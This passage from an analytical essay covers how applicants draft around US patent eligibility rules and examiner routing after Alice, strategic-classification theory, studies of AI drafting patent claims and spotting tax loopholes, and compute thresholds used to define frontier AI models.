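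- In September it reversed a trial judge who had found claims to calculating profitability eligible, according to Esfandiari (2026), in *CAFC Finds Profitability-Calculation Patent Claims Ineligible*.

In July, however, the court partly revived a suit against Amazon over digital picture frames, as Esfandiari reports in *CAFC Partially Reverses Ineligibility Ruling on Digital Picture Frame Patents*. McMichael and Tamimi's *Federal Circuit Issues Precedential Decision Reframing Patent Eligibility Analysis Under Section 101* describes a case in which the patent failed but the court accepted that an improvement may count even if the claim doesn't explicitly mention it. McMichael and Tamimi consider that close to the office's guidance. The record of losses also overstates the risk to an average software patent, because defendants raise eligibility mainly against claims that look vulnerable.

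USAA argued that judges have "no principled way" of identifying an abstract idea, but several academics have found that courts apply *Alice* predictably, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court's Patent Drought Leaves Key Debates Unresolved*. They could both be right, because if judges reject most of the software claims that defendants challenge, a lawyer can predict the outcome fairly well without being able to say what "abstract" means. The Supreme Court shows little interest in settling the matter. On 16 November it refused two more eligibility petitions about computer-related inventions (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*).

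### The bill in Congress

Congress could replace the test by passing the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act of 2025, which would substitute a list in the statute for all judge-made exclusions. C4IP (2026), a lobbying coalition that Iancu co-chairs, supports the bill, arguing that the courts have shut out medical diagnostics and many computer inventions. The full Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on 14 July. Some senators strongly supported the bill, while others had reservations about its effect on healthcare costs (Law360, *Patent Eligibility Bill Divides Senators Over Health Costs*). Its main sponsor, Thom Tillis, signalled that he was willing to adjust it to address concerns about gene patents (McDermott, 2026, *Tillis Signals Willingness to Tweak PERA Amid Gene Patenting Concerns*). The bill was still only a proposal on 19 November (Crane, 2026, *PERA*).

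For software, the bill would exclude from patenting any process that is substantially economic, financial or social, even if a step refers to a machine, unless people could not practically perform the process without a machine. Examiners and judges could no longer discount an element for being conventional, which would end the second step of *Alice*. Instead, they would have to decide what people can practically do without a machine. The simple van planner would benefit if its lawyer limited the claim to rounds of at least ten stops.

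## How applicants drafted around the US business-method examiners

Alexander Graham Bell applied for his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, under the title "Improvement in Telegraphy". The US government later sued to cancel the patent, alleging that Bell had kept the wording vague on purpose. According to the government, as Crouch recounts in *An Old Trick in the Patent Book*, the examiner didn't realise that Bell was claiming the transmission of speech and so never searched for earlier work on it. That work included inventions by Reis and Meucci, and a notice that Elisha Gray had filed at the patent office the same day Bell applied. Bell got his patent about three weeks later, and it survived the lawsuits.

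The allegation has a weak point, since one of Bell's claims openly covered sending "vocal or other sounds" by telegraph. But applicants could influence which field an examiner searched, because examiners search the field an application seems to belong to, and that depends on how the applicant writes it.

Today an application's wording also affects which examiner reviews it. Lawyers use the term "targeted drafting" for wording an application so that it reaches examiners who are likely to allow it, and Crouch reports that software vendors have marketed tools for this for years. After *Alice*, applicants with business software had good reason to avoid the business-method units, where eligibility rejections had become the norm.

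### How an application reaches its examiner

The USPTO divides its examiners into technology centres, and each centre into art units that each handle one field. The business-method units belong to Technology Center 3600. At the time of the Supreme Court's *Alice* decision, contractors gave each new application a class, based mainly on its most comprehensive claim. The class determined the art unit, and a supervisor there passed the application to an examiner.

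Class 705 covers business data processing, and class 706 covers artificial intelligence, including neural networks. A courier firm's van-planning software that learns travel times from past journeys fits both descriptions. The application will probably end up in class 705 if the lawyer writes about delivery costs, but the same code has a good chance of ending up in class 706 if the lawyer writes about training a network.

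According to IPWatchdog's *Avoid the Patent Pit of Despair*, two similar computing applications can end up in very different units, one that allows 80% or more of its applications and another that allows 40% or fewer. Some units allow less than 10%. Appeals don't close the gap. *Eligible Subject Matter at the Patent Office* (Kesan and Wang, 2020) cites a survey of 500 appeals after *Alice* in which the appeal board fully upheld the examiner in 80% of business-method cases, compared with 55% to 66% in the three computing centres.

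These figures probably exaggerate the effect of routing, because the units receive different applications and have different examiners. A unit that receives mostly hedging schemes would allow few of them even if its examiners were generous. Measuring the effect of routing alone would require two units to examine the same application, but in practice only one does.

### A charging station with and without a bill

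In 2020 the patent attorney Gene Quinn showed on IPWatchdog how small a change might send an application to a different art unit. The Federal Circuit had held claims to a charging station for electric vehicles abstract in 2019, but the patent office had since granted a patent on another charging station. Quinn rewrote that patent's main claim as a method and entered the text into Pathways 2.0, a LexisNexis tool that predicts which art unit will get an application and shows how often that unit allows applications.

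1. The first version was detailed. A control unit receives a request to charge, sensors check that two hollowed-out components line up, the station converts power from the grid to a radio signal above 500 megahertz, and a transmitter sends it to the car. The tool was 52% confident of a unit with an allowance rate of 82.1%, and 14% confident of one with 81.6%.
2. Quinn took out the sensors, the components and the frequency. The rates for the two likeliest units hardly changed, at 81.2% and 82.1%. But a business-method unit now came third, with an allowance rate nearly 40 percentage points lower.
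3. Quinn then added one step to the second version: "billing an account of the user for the power received". The tool now pointed to the business-method units.

The billing step narrows the claim, since a station that gives power away would infringe the second version but not the third. Adding a step can't make a claim less new or more obvious, so on those tests the third version should be at least as easy to patent. But the billing step, which has nothing to do with how the car charges, would have sent the application to examiners who refuse far more applications.

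Quinn's advice was to build claims around anything other than making money. The charging company would have lost no protection by following it, since the second version also covers rivals who send a bill. Applicants at the EPO usually have to give up some protection to satisfy an examiner, but this company could get both a broader claim and a friendlier examiner by deleting a few words. That works only if the invention has something technical in it besides the business idea. A company whose only new idea is to charge less for power at night can't leave out the billing.

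Nobody filed the claims in this experiment, so the results are only predictions from a tool, and a reader reasonably asked for data on the tool's accuracy. IPWatchdog acknowledges that the people who classify applications consider the whole document, although it says the claims matter most for staying out of class 705.

Harness IP (2017) describes another technique, putting a hardware claim first and the pure software claims second or third. One practitioner who commented on Quinn's article copied the wording of an art unit's description to get an application sent there, and filed follow-up applications to escape a bad unit or examiner.

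These attempts didn't always succeed. In a comment on IPWatchdog's *Changes in Patent Language to Ensure Eligibility Under Alice*, Mark Nowotarski recalled that the chief patent counsel of a large credit card company was confident its outside lawyers knew how to avoid Technology Center 3600. Nowotarski looked up their filings and found that the patent office was still classifying them as business methods.

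### Choosing when to cite a patent

An applicant can also influence the choice of examiner without changing the claims or the description. US applicants must tell the patent office about relevant earlier patents they know of, but they can do this in several statements, some filed after the office has picked an examiner. The patents in the first statement can affect which examiner the office picks, because they suggest which examiners have handled similar inventions.

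In *Can firms avoid tough patent examiners through examiner‐shopping?*, Barber and Diestre (2022) looked for signs of examiner-shopping in 9,763 applications from 2000 to 2006. Firms were more likely to cite a patent in the first statement if a lenient examiner had handled it. If a tough examiner had handled it, they tended to wait to cite it until the office had assigned their own application to an examiner.

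The tactic is risky because lenient examiners usually grant weaker patents, which are more likely to end up in court and lose there. Barber and Diestre found the tactic mainly among firms with a lot at stake in fields crowded with other companies' patents, and only where lawsuits were unlikely. They warn that such fields fill up with weak patents because nobody challenges them. Their data aren't specific to business methods. The data also end eight years before *Alice*, so the decision can't have started the practice of shopping for examiners, though it gave some applicants a stronger reason to do it.

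### Applications written before and after Alice

Kesan and Wang looked for evidence that applicants had learned from the decision. They collected 4.48 million office actions, the letters in which examiners allow or reject applications, from January 2012 to December 2016. For business methods, they compared how often the final actions, meaning allowances and final rejections, included an eligibility rejection. (Even after a "final" rejection, an applicant can pay to continue.)

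| Business-method applications | Final actions with an eligibility rejection |
|---|---|
| Examined before *Alice* | 25.59% |
| Filed before *Alice*, examined after it | 74.26% |
| Filed and examined after *Alice* | 49.62% |

The middle row mostly shows how examiners reacted to *Alice*, because lawyers had written those applications without knowing about the decision and could no longer add technical detail. The lawyers who wrote the applications in the last row knew about it from the start. Those applications had a rejection rate about 25 percentage points lower than the middle row's, which cancels roughly half of the increase.

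Elsewhere in the article, Kesan and Wang give 8.52%, 45.44% and 14.11% for what appear to be the same three groups. They don't explain the difference. The higher figures come from a part of the analysis on applications already rejected once on eligibility, so they may describe only those. In both sets of figures, the rate rises steeply and then falls.

Kesan and Wang also used manufacturing devices as a control group, because examiners there hardly ever raise eligibility. They report results in odds, the chance of an eligibility rejection divided by the chance of avoiding one. For business-method applications filed before *Alice*, their coefficient of 1.518 implies that the decision multiplied the odds by e^1.518, or about 4.6, relative to the control group. For applications filed afterwards, the coefficient is −0.383, which multiplies the odds by about 0.7. Compared with applicants before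 *Alice*, the later applicants did slightly better by that measure, but they found the objection harder to overcome once an examiner had raised it.

Some lawyers had surely learned what to write, but Kesan and Wang's percentages don't distinguish this from other ways applicants could have responded. The lawyer for a company with a van planner could have lowered the risk of rejection by describing the same planner as a way of saving memory (redescription). The company could also have built a planner that really does use less memory (redesign), or decided that its planner had no chance and not applied.

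The last possibility could produce the whole fall on its own. Suppose companies file 100 applications and examiners reject 74. If the companies stop filing 48 of those 74, examiners reject 26 of the remaining 52. The rejection rate falls from 74% to 50%, even though the remaining applications are no better than before.

The group that Kesan and Wang call business methods is also broad, covering all of Technology Center 3600, which examines inventions in transport, construction and agriculture as well. By their counts, finance and e-commerce account for less than a quarter of the center's office actions. They found that applicants in those two fields, the ones closest to the settlement scheme in Alice, did not adjust successfully. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from other fields, or from a fall in the share of finance and e-commerce applications.

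Targeted drafting may still have worked in finance despite that failure. If lawyers had steered the more technical finance applications to other centres, only those that nobody could plausibly describe as anything but finance would have remained. Examiners would have kept rejecting most of these, however well the steering worked.

The data also end 30 months after *Alice*, so few of the later applications had reached a final decision, and those that had were decided quickly. Examiners handled the later applications at a later date on average, when some examiners could already rely on *Enfish* and newer guidance from the patent office. Some of the fall may therefore come from changes in how examiners decided applications rather than how applicants drafted them.

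### The missing applications

Class 705 filings fell 52.4% in the year after Alice, according to Managing IP's *US business method patent applications fall 52.4% after Alice*. Kesan and Wang found falls of 58% in finance and 79% in e-commerce over roughly the first year. Their counts exaggerate the drop because they include only applications that an examiner had acted on, and some of the later ones were still waiting.

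In Kesan and Wang's second count, taken from the office's application records, monthly filings in Technology Center 3600 were 8.6% lower after *Alice* than before it, while all US applications were down 10.6%. The centre's filings fell no more than filings overall, so any special effect of *Alice* was confined to a narrower group such as class 705. A fall in class 705 is ambiguous, because the count drops both when a company never files an application and when a lawyer moves one to class 706.

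There is also evidence that some owners let their patents lapse. A US patent lapses unless its owner pays renewal fees 3.5, 7.5 and 11.5 years after the grant. *Alice's Aftermath* (Daily 2017) used other patents to predict that owners would let 1,561 software and business-method patents lapse each month, but the actual figure was 2,763. By April 2017, about 41,000 more patents had lapsed than predicted, out of roughly a million in force when the Supreme Court ruled.

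This evidence is useful because the owner of a granted patent can't redraft it much and must decide whether the existing wording is worth another fee. Daily acknowledges that the timing doesn't prove *Alice* was the cause. The estimate also falls to about 27,000 if the effect starts with the Supreme Court's ruling rather than the Federal Circuit's decision a year earlier. But the evidence makes the arithmetic above more realistic, because if *Alice* led owners to give up tens of thousands of granted patents, it probably also led some companies to give up on weak applications before filing.

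Daily also reports an estimate by Mark Summerfield that *Alice* eliminated about 75% of business-method applications, and that the remaining applications were then about as likely to succeed as patent applications in general. This is roughly consistent with the weak applications having disappeared, but the remaining applicants may also have had better lawyers.

### Did the documents change?

Patents changed after *Alice*, as we would expect if applicants had rewritten their applications in response. An analysis of patent language on IPWatchdog compared patents issued from 2010 to 2017. The average first claim shrank from 257 words in 2010 to 247 in 2014, then grew by about 8.5% between 2015 and 2016 and by 16% the following year. The number of different words in the claim also rose, so the added length wasn't just repetition. Descriptions grew from about 12,400 words in 2010–2013 to more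 than 14,700 in 2015–2017.

IPWatchdog considers the longer claims a success for *Alice*, because extra words usually narrow a claim. It suggests the longer descriptions may include more statements of technical benefits, which a lawyer can quote to an examiner later. It also warns that an applicant might put "artificial intelligence" in the title to stay out of class 705 and so hide what the invention is for. Early data showed more use of the phrase, but the sample was small.

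The analysis covers only issued patents, and applicants often add words to a claim during examination to get past a rejection. The claims may therefore have grown longer because examiners demanded more, not because lawyers changed how they wrote first drafts.

A much larger study, Crouch's *The Expanding Patent Document* (2026), casts doubt on the figures for descriptions. It covers 7.6 million published applications from 2005 to early 2025. Over that time, the average description grew from about 7,600 words to more than 13,000, while the number of claims fell. Crouch expected to find a break in drafting around 2014 or 2015, as lawyers loaded their descriptions with technical detail, but found none at *Alice* or at any other change in the law. Description length also did not follow the office's allowance rate, which swung by nearly 30%. The longer descriptions on IPWatchdog therefore look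 mostly like part of a trend that was already under way.

This is strong evidence against the idea that *Alice* made patent applications longer in general, but weaker evidence against targeted drafting. Business methods are a small part of the 7.6 million applications, so a sharp change there could easily go unnoticed in the average. Length is also a poor measure of steering. Quinn's charging station would have avoided the business-method units if about ten words had been cut, and changing "customer" to "user" throughout an application doesn't alter its length.

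Monte Falcoff and Ravi Sinha, two patent attorneys at Harness IP, said in 2017 that they hadn't seen a significant increase in art-unit shopping after *Alice*. Lawyers had long used this practice to find shorter queues or friendlier examiners. Falcoff thought a claim should above all cover the client's product and block competitors, which is sensible because an easily won patent isn't worth much if competitors can avoid it. Sinha, a former examiner, pointed out that examiners can send away an application too far outside their field.

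Other lawyers disagreed. One who commented on IPWatchdog in 2017 said they did everything possible to stay out of Technology Center 3600 and hadn't had an application go there since *Alice*. Another said that chemistry and biotechnology lawyers who attended a seminar on the importance of art units thought the idea was nonsense, at least in their own fields. These are all anecdotes, and people who comment on an article about avoiding examiners probably favor the practice more than most lawyers do. But the accounts could all be accurate, since the practice was old, it mattered mainly in software, and some firms took it much more seriously than others.

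### Routing by the whole document

By 2022 the office had changed how it assigns applications. Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *USPTO's New Process for Docketing Patent Applications to Examiners* (2022) compares the old and new systems. The old one usually relied on a single class, taken from the most comprehensive claim. Under the new one, an application typically gets several classification symbols based on everything it discloses. Software compares these symbols with a portfolio of each examiner's past applications and accounts for the examiner's current workload. Supervisors can correct the result.

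In theory, this deals with Quinn's example quite well. If the lawyer deletes the billing step from the claim but the description still spends five pages on payments, those pages count. The lawyer could delete them too, but if the company then wanted to claim its payment system, it would have to file a new application with a later date, and somebody else might have published the idea by then. Steering has become riskier, at least for companies that care about the part they would have to leave out.

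Applicants can still draft around the business-method examiners, because they write the description as well as the claims. The software also gives lawyers a more precise target. In 2020 an IPWatchdog commenter who signed as "An Examiner" forecast the change and predicted that it would make the Pathways tool useless unless somebody reprogrammed it to predict individual examiners. The office may also give the claims more weight again. Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner expects further versions of the software and mentions this as a possible change, which would restore some of applicants' earlier ability to avoid these examiners through the wording of their claims.

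Drew Hirshfeld, one of the two presenters of that comparison, was a former Commissioner for Patents who had run the whole office until April 2022. The slides advise lawyers not to try to game the system. They also recommend using the office's class definitions when drafting claims, give the definitions of classes 705 and 706 as examples, and warn against claiming a business method by accident. A lawyer may write the same application whether they follow this advice to get an accurate classification or to get a lenient examiner.

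The new system's stated purpose was to assign applications more accurately, and it may have done so. But Crouch wrote in 2026 that patent attorneys still practice targeted drafting, with better tools than before. How often targeted drafting now succeeds is much less clear. A fair test would compare where similar inventions were assigned under each system. The number of applications in class 705 is not enough to answer this, because it also falls when companies stop applying.

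## When AI makes redrafting cheap

Wording a patent application to avoid the business-method examiners takes a lawyer's time, which limits how many versions a company can afford to try. *PatentScore* (2025), a paper on grading AI-written claims, puts drafting one application at 30 to 40 hours and $5,000 to $15,000. A language model can produce another version in minutes. Strategic classification, a theory from computer science, describes what happens to a category when getting into it becomes cheaper.

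### Who crosses the line

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well, so a school might count books when it chooses students. Parents who know this can buy many books that nobody reads.

The theory treats this as a game with two moves. The authority publishes a rule, and then each person decides whether to change what the authority sees. In the simplest version, crossing the line is worth *b*, and each unit of movement toward it subtracts *c* from that gain. A person who is *d* units short loses *d* × *c* by moving, so crossing is worthwhile if *d* is no more than *b*/*c*.

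Suppose a patent office scores how technical each application is, from 0 to 100, and allows those that score at least 60. A patent is worth $20,000, and a lawyer charges $5,000 to raise the score by one point through better wording. An applicant can buy up to four points without losing money, so applications that deserve at least 56 get patents. If AI cuts the price to $500 a point, the limit rises to 40 points, and an application that deserves 20 gets a patent.

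The office can respond by raising the line by the width of the band. Only applications that deserve at least 60 will then find it worth paying to get across, so the right ones succeed again. But many of them now have to pay for wording they didn't previously need. With one application at each whole-number score, the results are:

| | $5,000 a point | $500 a point |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the band | 4 points | 40 points |
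| New line | 64 | 100 |
| Deserving applications that must now pay | 4 | 40 |
| What they pay in total | $50,000 | $410,000 |

If redrafting becomes ten times cheaper and the office raises the line enough to offset it fully, deserving applicants end up spending about eight times as much on redrafting. Below $500 a point, the office can't fully offset redrafting, because the line would have to be above the top of the scale. At $250 a point, for example, an application can gain 80 points, so the line would have to be at 140.

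In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the "social burden" as the average cost to people who deserve to pass. They prove that, under fairly general assumptions about costs, an authority that becomes more accurate by tightening its rule against gaming always increases this burden. The burden is also heavier for those who pay more to raise their scores. If a small firm pays $1,000 a point and a large one $500, a small firm whose application deserves 60 would have to spend $40,000 to reach the new line at 100. Every small firm whose application deserves less than 80 gives up, while large firms with the same inventions get their patents.

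Milli and colleagues illustrate the problem with 301,536 US credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. If a lender raises its threshold to guard against people who inflate their scores, creditworthy black borrowers have to raise their scores more, on average, than creditworthy white borrowers do, and the gap between the groups widens.

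Cheap redrafting can also help the people who lose out under this theory. If AI lets both firms redraft for $500 a point, the small firm's disadvantage disappears. As long as the line stays at 60, a good invention with a badly written application is also more likely to get the patent it deserves.

Unlike the office in this example, real authorities rarely know what a change costs each applicant, and features seldom fit on a single scale. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to choose a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure, but proved that for costs in general even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this intractability result to finding a rule that is merely better than its close neighbours.

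### Changing the words and changing the product

Hardt's model counts every change as gaming, which is unfair to parents who buy books and read them to their children. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) distinguishes effort that only raises a score from effort that improves what the score is supposed to measure.

In their main example, a teacher grades a test and some homework. A student can study, which improves both marks, or cheat on the test and copy the homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. The student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying to match an hour of study. Studying is quicker, and the teacher can weight the two marks to make studying the student's best choice.

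Now suppose AI makes both tricks more productive, at 5 points an hour. The student can match an hour of study with 24 minutes of each, or 48 minutes in total. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in this situation no reasonable grading scheme will get the student to study, however the teacher weights the marks. ("Reasonable" means roughly that a better mark never lowers the grade and some better mark always raises it.)

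But the teacher needs only one mark that is hard to fake. Suppose supervision cuts the gain from cheating on the test to 1 point an hour, half of what an hour of study adds to the test score. The teacher can then base the grade mostly on the test, and it matters much less how easy the homework is to copy.

Software also has features of both kinds. The van planner's lawyer can change the application's title, call customers "users" and add a paragraph about saving memory without changing the code. But rewording the application does not change how much memory the planner uses or how many comparisons it makes. Easier redrafting therefore directly weakens a test based on the description, but not one based on measurements of the running program.

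Amending a claim falls in between. Adding a satellite receiver to the claim requires only a change of wording, but the owner loses protection against rivals whose planners work without one. AI reduces the cost of writing the amendment but not the value of the lost protection. If writing accounts for $4,500 of a $5,000 unit and lost protection for $500, making the writing free widens the band from 4 points to 40. If the amounts are reversed, the band widens only to about 4.4 points. The European Patent Office's test of inventive step usually makes applicants narrow their claims, while its entry test requires only a mention of hardware. This is a reason to expect the inventive-step test to withstand cheap drafting better than the entry test.

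AI can weaken the harder tests indirectly, because language models also write code and so make redesigning software less work. A company could ask a model to find the smallest change to its planner that would satisfy a rule, then have it make the change.

### How well models draft and amend claims

Published tests suggest that models can already do much of the writing. Jiang, Sun and Goetz (2026), in *When Reasoning Hurts Legal Drafting*, asked licensed patent attorneys to compare AI-written claims with the granted versions. Claims from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 87.5 out of 100, and 92.7 when the prompt told the model to identify and organise the invention's features before writing.

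The extra instruction mattered for one invention, a humid container for an artificial eye lens. Its core was a water reservoir made from small holes or rough surfaces inside the tray. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o described the container but left out that detail. A claim that broad could easily fail for lack of novelty.

The models had an advantage because each worked from the full description of a granted patent. *Benchmarking Patent Drafting from Inventor-Style Disclosures* (2026), by the same three researchers, used something closer to an inventor's notes. They had a model rewrite patents in plain English at about a ninth of the length, then asked other models to write complete applications from these notes. An AI judge gave GPT-5's claims 91.1 out of 100. Patent experts compared systems on 60 cases and preferred GPT-5 more often than the researchers' own system on completeness, clarity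 and legal quality. The notes were still easier to work from than real ones, because they contained all the technical information a drafter needed, and inventors often leave some out.

The scores are also hard to interpret. The AI judge in the first study gave 76.5 to the kind of claims that attorneys had scored at 92.7. *Towards Better Evaluation for Generated Patent Claims* (2025) calls reliable automatic scoring an unresolved problem. More importantly, an examiner can reject a claim that closely resembles a granted one, and neither study tested whether claims would pass examination.

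Amending a claim is closer to redescription, because the applicant already knows what the examiner objected to. *Grounded Revision vs. Prior Injection* (Leo, Min and colleagues, 2026) presents 7,385 US cases with the claims before and after a first rejection. When applicants modified a claim, they typically changed only about 7% of its characters. When four models amended claims from 100 of these cases, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4 changed about 62% and 79% as much text as the real applicants had, while two smaller models changed more than the applicants. A light edit that satisfies the examiner is good for the applicant because it probably gives up less protection, but the study didn't test whether any of the amendments would have won a patent.

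Models also write good replies to patent rejections. *PatRe* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) used 480 recent US patents to test models as both applicant and examiner. An AI judge gave GPT-5-mini's replies to rejections 9.18 out of 10, and they answered 90.5% of the examiners' points. When the model wrote the examiner's letter instead, it scored between 4.56 and 5.39, and its decision matched the real one only about half the time.

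This comparison exaggerates the applicant's advantage. The person replying has a list of objections to answer, while the examiner has to find them. And since all 480 applications became patents, someone had already overcome the objections. But real applicants have the list too, so part of the advantage is genuine.

*Unintended Negative Impacts of Promotional Language in Patent Evaluation* (2026) examined nearly 3 million US applications and found that promotional wording was associated with higher rejection rates, even though the applications that used it tended to be more novel. The study wasn't about AI, and the link may not be causal. If it is, a model could raise an applicant's chances by removing that wording.

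### Use and effects

Companies already sell AI drafting tools to patent lawyers. Leo and colleagues name two, from Patsnap and IPRally. The vendors claim that retrieving earlier amendments improves new ones. Leo and colleagues say they know of no peer-reviewed evaluation of this claim, and in their own tests retrieval made little difference. None of these studies measures how many attorneys use such tools or how often they file the drafts.

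The effect on patent offices is equally unclear. Wang and colleagues say that automatic drafting adds to the pressure on the USPTO. They report that the office had 837,928 unexamined applications in 2025 and took 20.5 months to send a first response. That backlog could have many causes, and they don't estimate how much of it comes from AI. None of the drafting studies compares rejection rates for applications written with and without AI.

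The effect of AI on patent applications is hard to study, partly because the USPTO normally publishes an application 18 months after filing. Most applications drafted with the models of 2026 are therefore still secret. Crouch's data on the length of applications end in early 2025, so they mostly predate capable drafting tools. A convincing study would also require knowing which applicants used AI, and they have little reason to disclose it.

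### Searching the tax code for gaps

Redrafting requires someone to know which words will work. AI could also find gaps in a law that nobody has noticed. Researchers have studied this most directly in tax, where a gap in the wording can be worth a lot of money.

*Shelter Check* (Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek, 2022) proposed using AI to search US tax law for ways to avoid tax, so that Congress or the Treasury could close the gaps before anyone used them. But if large accounting or law firms built the technology first, the result could be "a huge, silent hit to the treasury".

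Three years later, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme tested the idea in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025). They assembled 36 known strategies, most of them from the US tax authority's public list of schemes. The public descriptions omit details needed to carry out the schemes, so experts spent at least nine hours reconstructing each one.

In one scheme, a foreigner owns an asset that cost $100 and is now worth $20. The scheme is meant to let an American taxpayer claim the foreigner's $80 loss. The foreigner puts the asset in a trust, and a later step gives the American sole power to take the property or income of part of the trust. If the foreigner holds that power instead, the scheme fails.

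The researchers asked o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 whether each strategy was viable, meaning that it had enough legal basis to potentially avoid penalties. The models classified 34 or 35 of the 36 as viable, even without the experts' explanation. The researchers then replaced one step in each strategy so that it could no longer work. The models still classified between 12 and 20 of the 36 as viable, sometimes by assuming facts that nobody had given them.

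Blair-Stanek and colleagues found the models "generally mediocre but with occasional flashes of brilliance". None could consistently produce tax strategies that worked, but o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced one that appears to be workable and new. In a later article, quoted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026), the three recalled predicting in 2022 that AI could do this from the text of the law alone.

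A mediocre success rate may be enough for a tax adviser. Suppose one idea in 20 works, and a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour needs two hours to check each. Finding a working strategy then costs $40,000, which is cheap for a firm that can sell it to many wealthy clients. These experiments used models from mid-2025 or earlier, so current systems can probably do better, though how much better is unknown.

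### The same models in the hands of authorities

Authorities can use AI too. In 2018 the lawyer Ben Dugan trained a program on past examination records to predict from a claim's text whether it would fail the *Alice* test. A patent office could use a program like this to flag inconsistent decisions. But the program's predictions depend only on the claim's wording, which a lawyer can rewrite. Applicants could train their own version on the same public records and try a hundred drafts before filing one, much as Quinn used Pathways to see where a claim would be sent. Keeping the office's program secret would help only for a while, because outsiders can often work out a rule from its results, as Hardt and colleagues point out.

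Eligibility also seems particularly hard for models. In *PatRe*, they missed 48.8% of the eligibility objections that examiners raised, and they invented objections at a higher rate for eligibility (72.8%) than for any other ground. Most of the models were small, and examiners' decisions are an imperfect benchmark because examiners often disagree about eligibility. *The Patent Lottery* (2026) simulates many examiners to show the range of defensible decisions on one application. According to the paper, the simulated examiners are less accurate than human ones and should not be used to grant or reject applications.

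None of these papers evaluates a system that a patent office uses to decide eligibility. The USPTO's routing software chooses an examiner, who then decides eligibility, so its use provides little evidence about whether AI could make that decision well.

An authority would gain more from a model that checks the product against its description. If a company says its van planner saves memory, a model could read the code, run the planner and measure the memory it uses. As in the supervised test, better wording wouldn't change the result. Patent offices can seldom do this, because an applicant only has to describe an invention and may never have built it. A regulator that can demand access to a product is in a better position, although none of these studies tested a model on comparing descriptions with products.

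Authorities can also test a rule before they adopt it. The city council could ask a model to design planners that make fewer than a million comparisons but still send vans down residential streets. A competent model would probably suggest dynamic programming, a textbook technique, within minutes, and the council would learn that its limit was useless before any company did.

Researchers have built a prototype of this kind for tax. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a system that found a loophole by searching a formal version of the rules, and suggests that with enough computing power the public could check every new law this way. The main obstacle was translating the law into formal rules, which language models, even the larger ones, didn't do well enough. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) applies a similar approach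 to the US tax code, using a language model to help translate the law, then formal logic to detect contradictions.

Before the council publishes its limit, it can fix every gap the model finds by editing the draft. After that, a company needs to find only one gap and can use it the same day, while the council may need two years to amend the rule. The council would also have to repeat the search whenever a better model came out, because companies will use that model to look for gaps too.

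## Training-compute thresholds for frontier models

Lawmakers who wanted to single out the most advanced AI models, often called frontier models, were drawn to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because a company can't change that number by rewording a document. The usual threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Like the city council's limit of a million comparisons, it is vulnerable to better methods that reach the same result with less arithmetic.

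### Why lawmakers count operations

A language model learns from tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every active weight takes part in roughly six operations, two to make a prediction and four to work out how the weights should change. A common estimate is therefore

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model with 500 billion weights on 33 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³), or 10²⁶, operations. The developer normally chooses both numbers before training starts, so it can predict whether the law will apply before it has a finished model to test.

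*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* adds that regulators can verify compute and developers have trouble manipulating it. Compute also tracks performance more closely than the number of weights or the amount of data does. That connection rests on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers increase compute, data and weights. But scaling laws describe what happens when the training method stays roughly the same, and developers keep improving their methods.

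### The thresholds

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. These thresholds were to apply until the Department of Commerce wrote its own definition. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators had already begun to use the larger number.

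Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, sees no strong technical basis for it. No model on the market had crossed 10²⁶ in 2023, and the first to do so was Grok 3 in February 2025. Maldonado's comparison of later laws gives this picture:

| Measure | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | 10²⁶ | Revoked |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Enacted |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Enacted |
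| New York, RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | 10²⁶ | Enacted |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act | 10²⁶ | Federal draft |

The EU threshold is lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which companies can build into many products. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, whereas in the three states a model below their threshold is not a frontier model.

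The federal position is unsettled. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also require audits of leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

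A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, was before the House by July as H.R. 9925. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, calls it a possible first comprehensive federal framework. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that in November Trahan released a new version, which would set a federal floor. It was still a proposal, so the state definitions still applied.

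### What counts, and who has to comply

Developers usually train a model in stages. The first and largest, pretraining, gives it general abilities. Fine-tuning on selected data and reinforcement learning come later.

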